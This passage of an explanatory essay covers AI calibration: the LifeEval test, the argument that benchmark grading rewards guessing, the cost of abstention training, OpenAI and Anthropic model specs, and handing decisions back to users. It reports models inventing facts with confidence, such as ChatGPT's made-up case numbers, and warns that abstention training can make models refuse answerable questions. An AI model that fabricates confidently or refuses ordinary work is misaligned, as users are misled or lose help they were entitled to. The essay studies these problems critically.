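These sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers created a test called *LifeEval* in which they could change only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A wider range makes the question easier.

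The researchers calculated the true probability from American life tables. If the prediction is *k* years and the permitted error is *r*, the probability is

Σ *S*ᵢ · *q*ᵢ, summed over every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*.

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that they then die at that age. This scores the model against the odds for everyone of the same age and sex, so one unusually long life cannot make a good prediction look bad.

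| Permitted error | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence rose with the true probability of a correct answer, but not by enough. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. If people use a model's confidence to decide what to delegate, this pattern encourages them to rely on the model too much for the hardest questions (misuse) and too little for the easiest (disuse).

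On LifeEval, the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the others. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning did not help, but their test measured something different. Nobody can reliably predict a stranger's age at death to within a year, and a model can work out the odds from facts about the population. To predict whether it will fix a piece of software, a model needs information about its own abilities. The LifeEval result is therefore much stronger evidence that reasoning models can estimate uncertainty in the world than that they can recognise their own weaknesses.

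Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. The number is small, but the same problem affects other tests that have no way to score an admission of doubt.

### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are a major reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Its explanation starts with pretraining, where a model can learn spelling from regular patterns but has no pattern connecting a stranger's name with a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model with only pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case numbers, which ChatGPT invented for Schwartz, are a similar kind of fact.

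Models don't have to invent facts. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could respond "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could make a model more likely to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading encourages it to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit.

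Under this kind of grading, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A developer who trains models to do well on these tests, or picks the version with the highest score, therefore favours guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If its chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

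*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The 30% guess then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so "I don't know" is the better response.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 | Threshold of 0.9 |
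|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same rule applies to a user deciding whether to hand over a question, except that the user weighs the harm a wrong answer would do instead of the penalty. A product could let users set the threshold, so that a lawyer looking for precedents would get fewer guesses than someone looking for cat names.

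Web search doesn't remove the problem. When a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for guessing.

The argument shows what such grading rewards, but not how much models would still make up if the grading changed. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public benchmarks are scored. Benchmarks may be only part of the cause. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their preferences may make models express more confidence than they should.

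### What abstention costs

Training a model to abstain means teaching it to decline a question or say that it doesn't know. The basic method is to have it answer many questions with known answers, find those it usually gets wrong, and train it to respond to them by saying it doesn't know. This is meant to teach the model to do the same with other questions it would get wrong. But it could instead learn a crude shortcut, such as declining anything about people who are not famous. Further training may also teach it facts that it has learned to say it doesn't know.

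Even when abstention training works, the model loses some right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with high confidence in 60 of its answers and low confidence in the other 40. If developers then train it to abstain whenever its confidence is low, it will answer only 60 questions and lose at least 10 of its right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
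| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Abstains when confidence is low | 54 | 6 | 40 |

The model now gives 24 fewer wrong answers but 16 fewer right ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds (16/24) as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking for a drug dose would probably accept that trade-off, while someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and plans to check them might prefer the original model.

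With better discrimination between right and wrong answers, a model would lose fewer right answers by abstaining. If all 30 wrong answers were among the 40 low-confidence ones, abstaining on those 40 would remove every error and lose only ten right answers. Raising the confidence threshold without improving discrimination mostly replaces errors with refusals, which can turn misuse into disuse, as a general warning can.

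Comparing models only by how often they guess when they lack the right answer would hide this loss. In the table above, abstaining cuts that rate from 100% to 13% (6 out of 46), but the rate does not count the 16 right answers lost. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that lacks the right answer to 10 questions in 100 and guesses on 60% of them gives six wrong answers, the same number as a model that lacks the right answer to 60 and guesses on 10% of them.

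Developers can avoid refusals by training models to state their confidence instead. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and that score. If its answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09. Stating 100% gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and honestly stating how likely it is to be right. The user then sees both the answer and the doubt, but has to take the doubt seriously, and people often misread expressions of confidence.

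### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and both set standards beyond factual accuracy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version of its document, the Model Spec, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

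KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the new version has principles on supporting users' own understanding and decisions, and that under it models should make errors and risks visible. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an earlier revision, from August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The Texas instructor's question rested on such a premise, that ChatGPT could tell whether it had written an essay.

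In the constitution for Claude it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, which includes acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance and not expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on its answers. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

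Both companies therefore treat uncertainty as a matter of honesty and want to protect people's own judgement even when the model's answer is good. Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse comes closer to a rule for delegation, but it is hard to apply because a model would have to work out from a few messages whether a manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant would, on reflection, want someone else to define "qualified".

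Documents like these also leave hard cases open. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the old version solid and considers the new one similar overall. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The documents also do not show how models behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

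### Doubting an answer and handing back a decision

A model could state its confidence perfectly and still fail to notice that it should not make a decision alone. In the earlier example of three applicants, it could be certain that Ben comes first if productivity, team cohesion and leadership count equally, but it would have no basis for assuming that the employer wants that weighting. "I don't know" would be a poor response because the model knows everything it needs to about the applicants.

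What the assistant should do depends on what is missing:

| Request | What is missing | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a precedent, with no way to search | Knowledge of whether the case exists | Say that it doesn't know |
| Fix a long program | Knowledge of whether the model can do it | Give a realistic chance of success |
| Name the most "qualified" applicant | The employer's priorities | Show how the choice depends on them |
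| Decide whether to forgive a brother | The user's own view of what matters | Help the user work it out |

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their theory. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate but wrong for that person. Their definition of an error excludes this case because nobody can identify the mistake from the question and answer alone. Someone who meant landlines can say so afterwards, whereas the manager may not have decided on any priorities yet.

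During training, a grader can penalise wrong answers only if it knows the right one, and the question of which applicant is most "qualified" has no right answer. The grader could instead reward the model for pointing out that the choice depends on the employer's priorities. In practice, the developer would then have to decide which questions deserve this treatment. A model trained to do this too often would ask users about their priorities even for minor choices, such as the font for a party invitation.

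Researchers could test whether a model knows and states its limits by giving it pairs of requests. In the first, a manager asks for the most qualified applicant, and in the second, the manager adds that productivity matters twice as much as everything else together. A good assistant would ask about priorities in the first case and name the applicant who best fits that priority in the second. Naming someone both times would take over the manager's decision, while asking both times would withhold help. Counting both kinds of failure would make it harder for a developer to reduce one by increasing the other.

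Users may not reward the better behaviour, since they tend to approve of conversations in which an assistant takes over their judgement. The person writing the request can also rule it out, as Fox did by demanding a very short yes-or-no answer about each grant.
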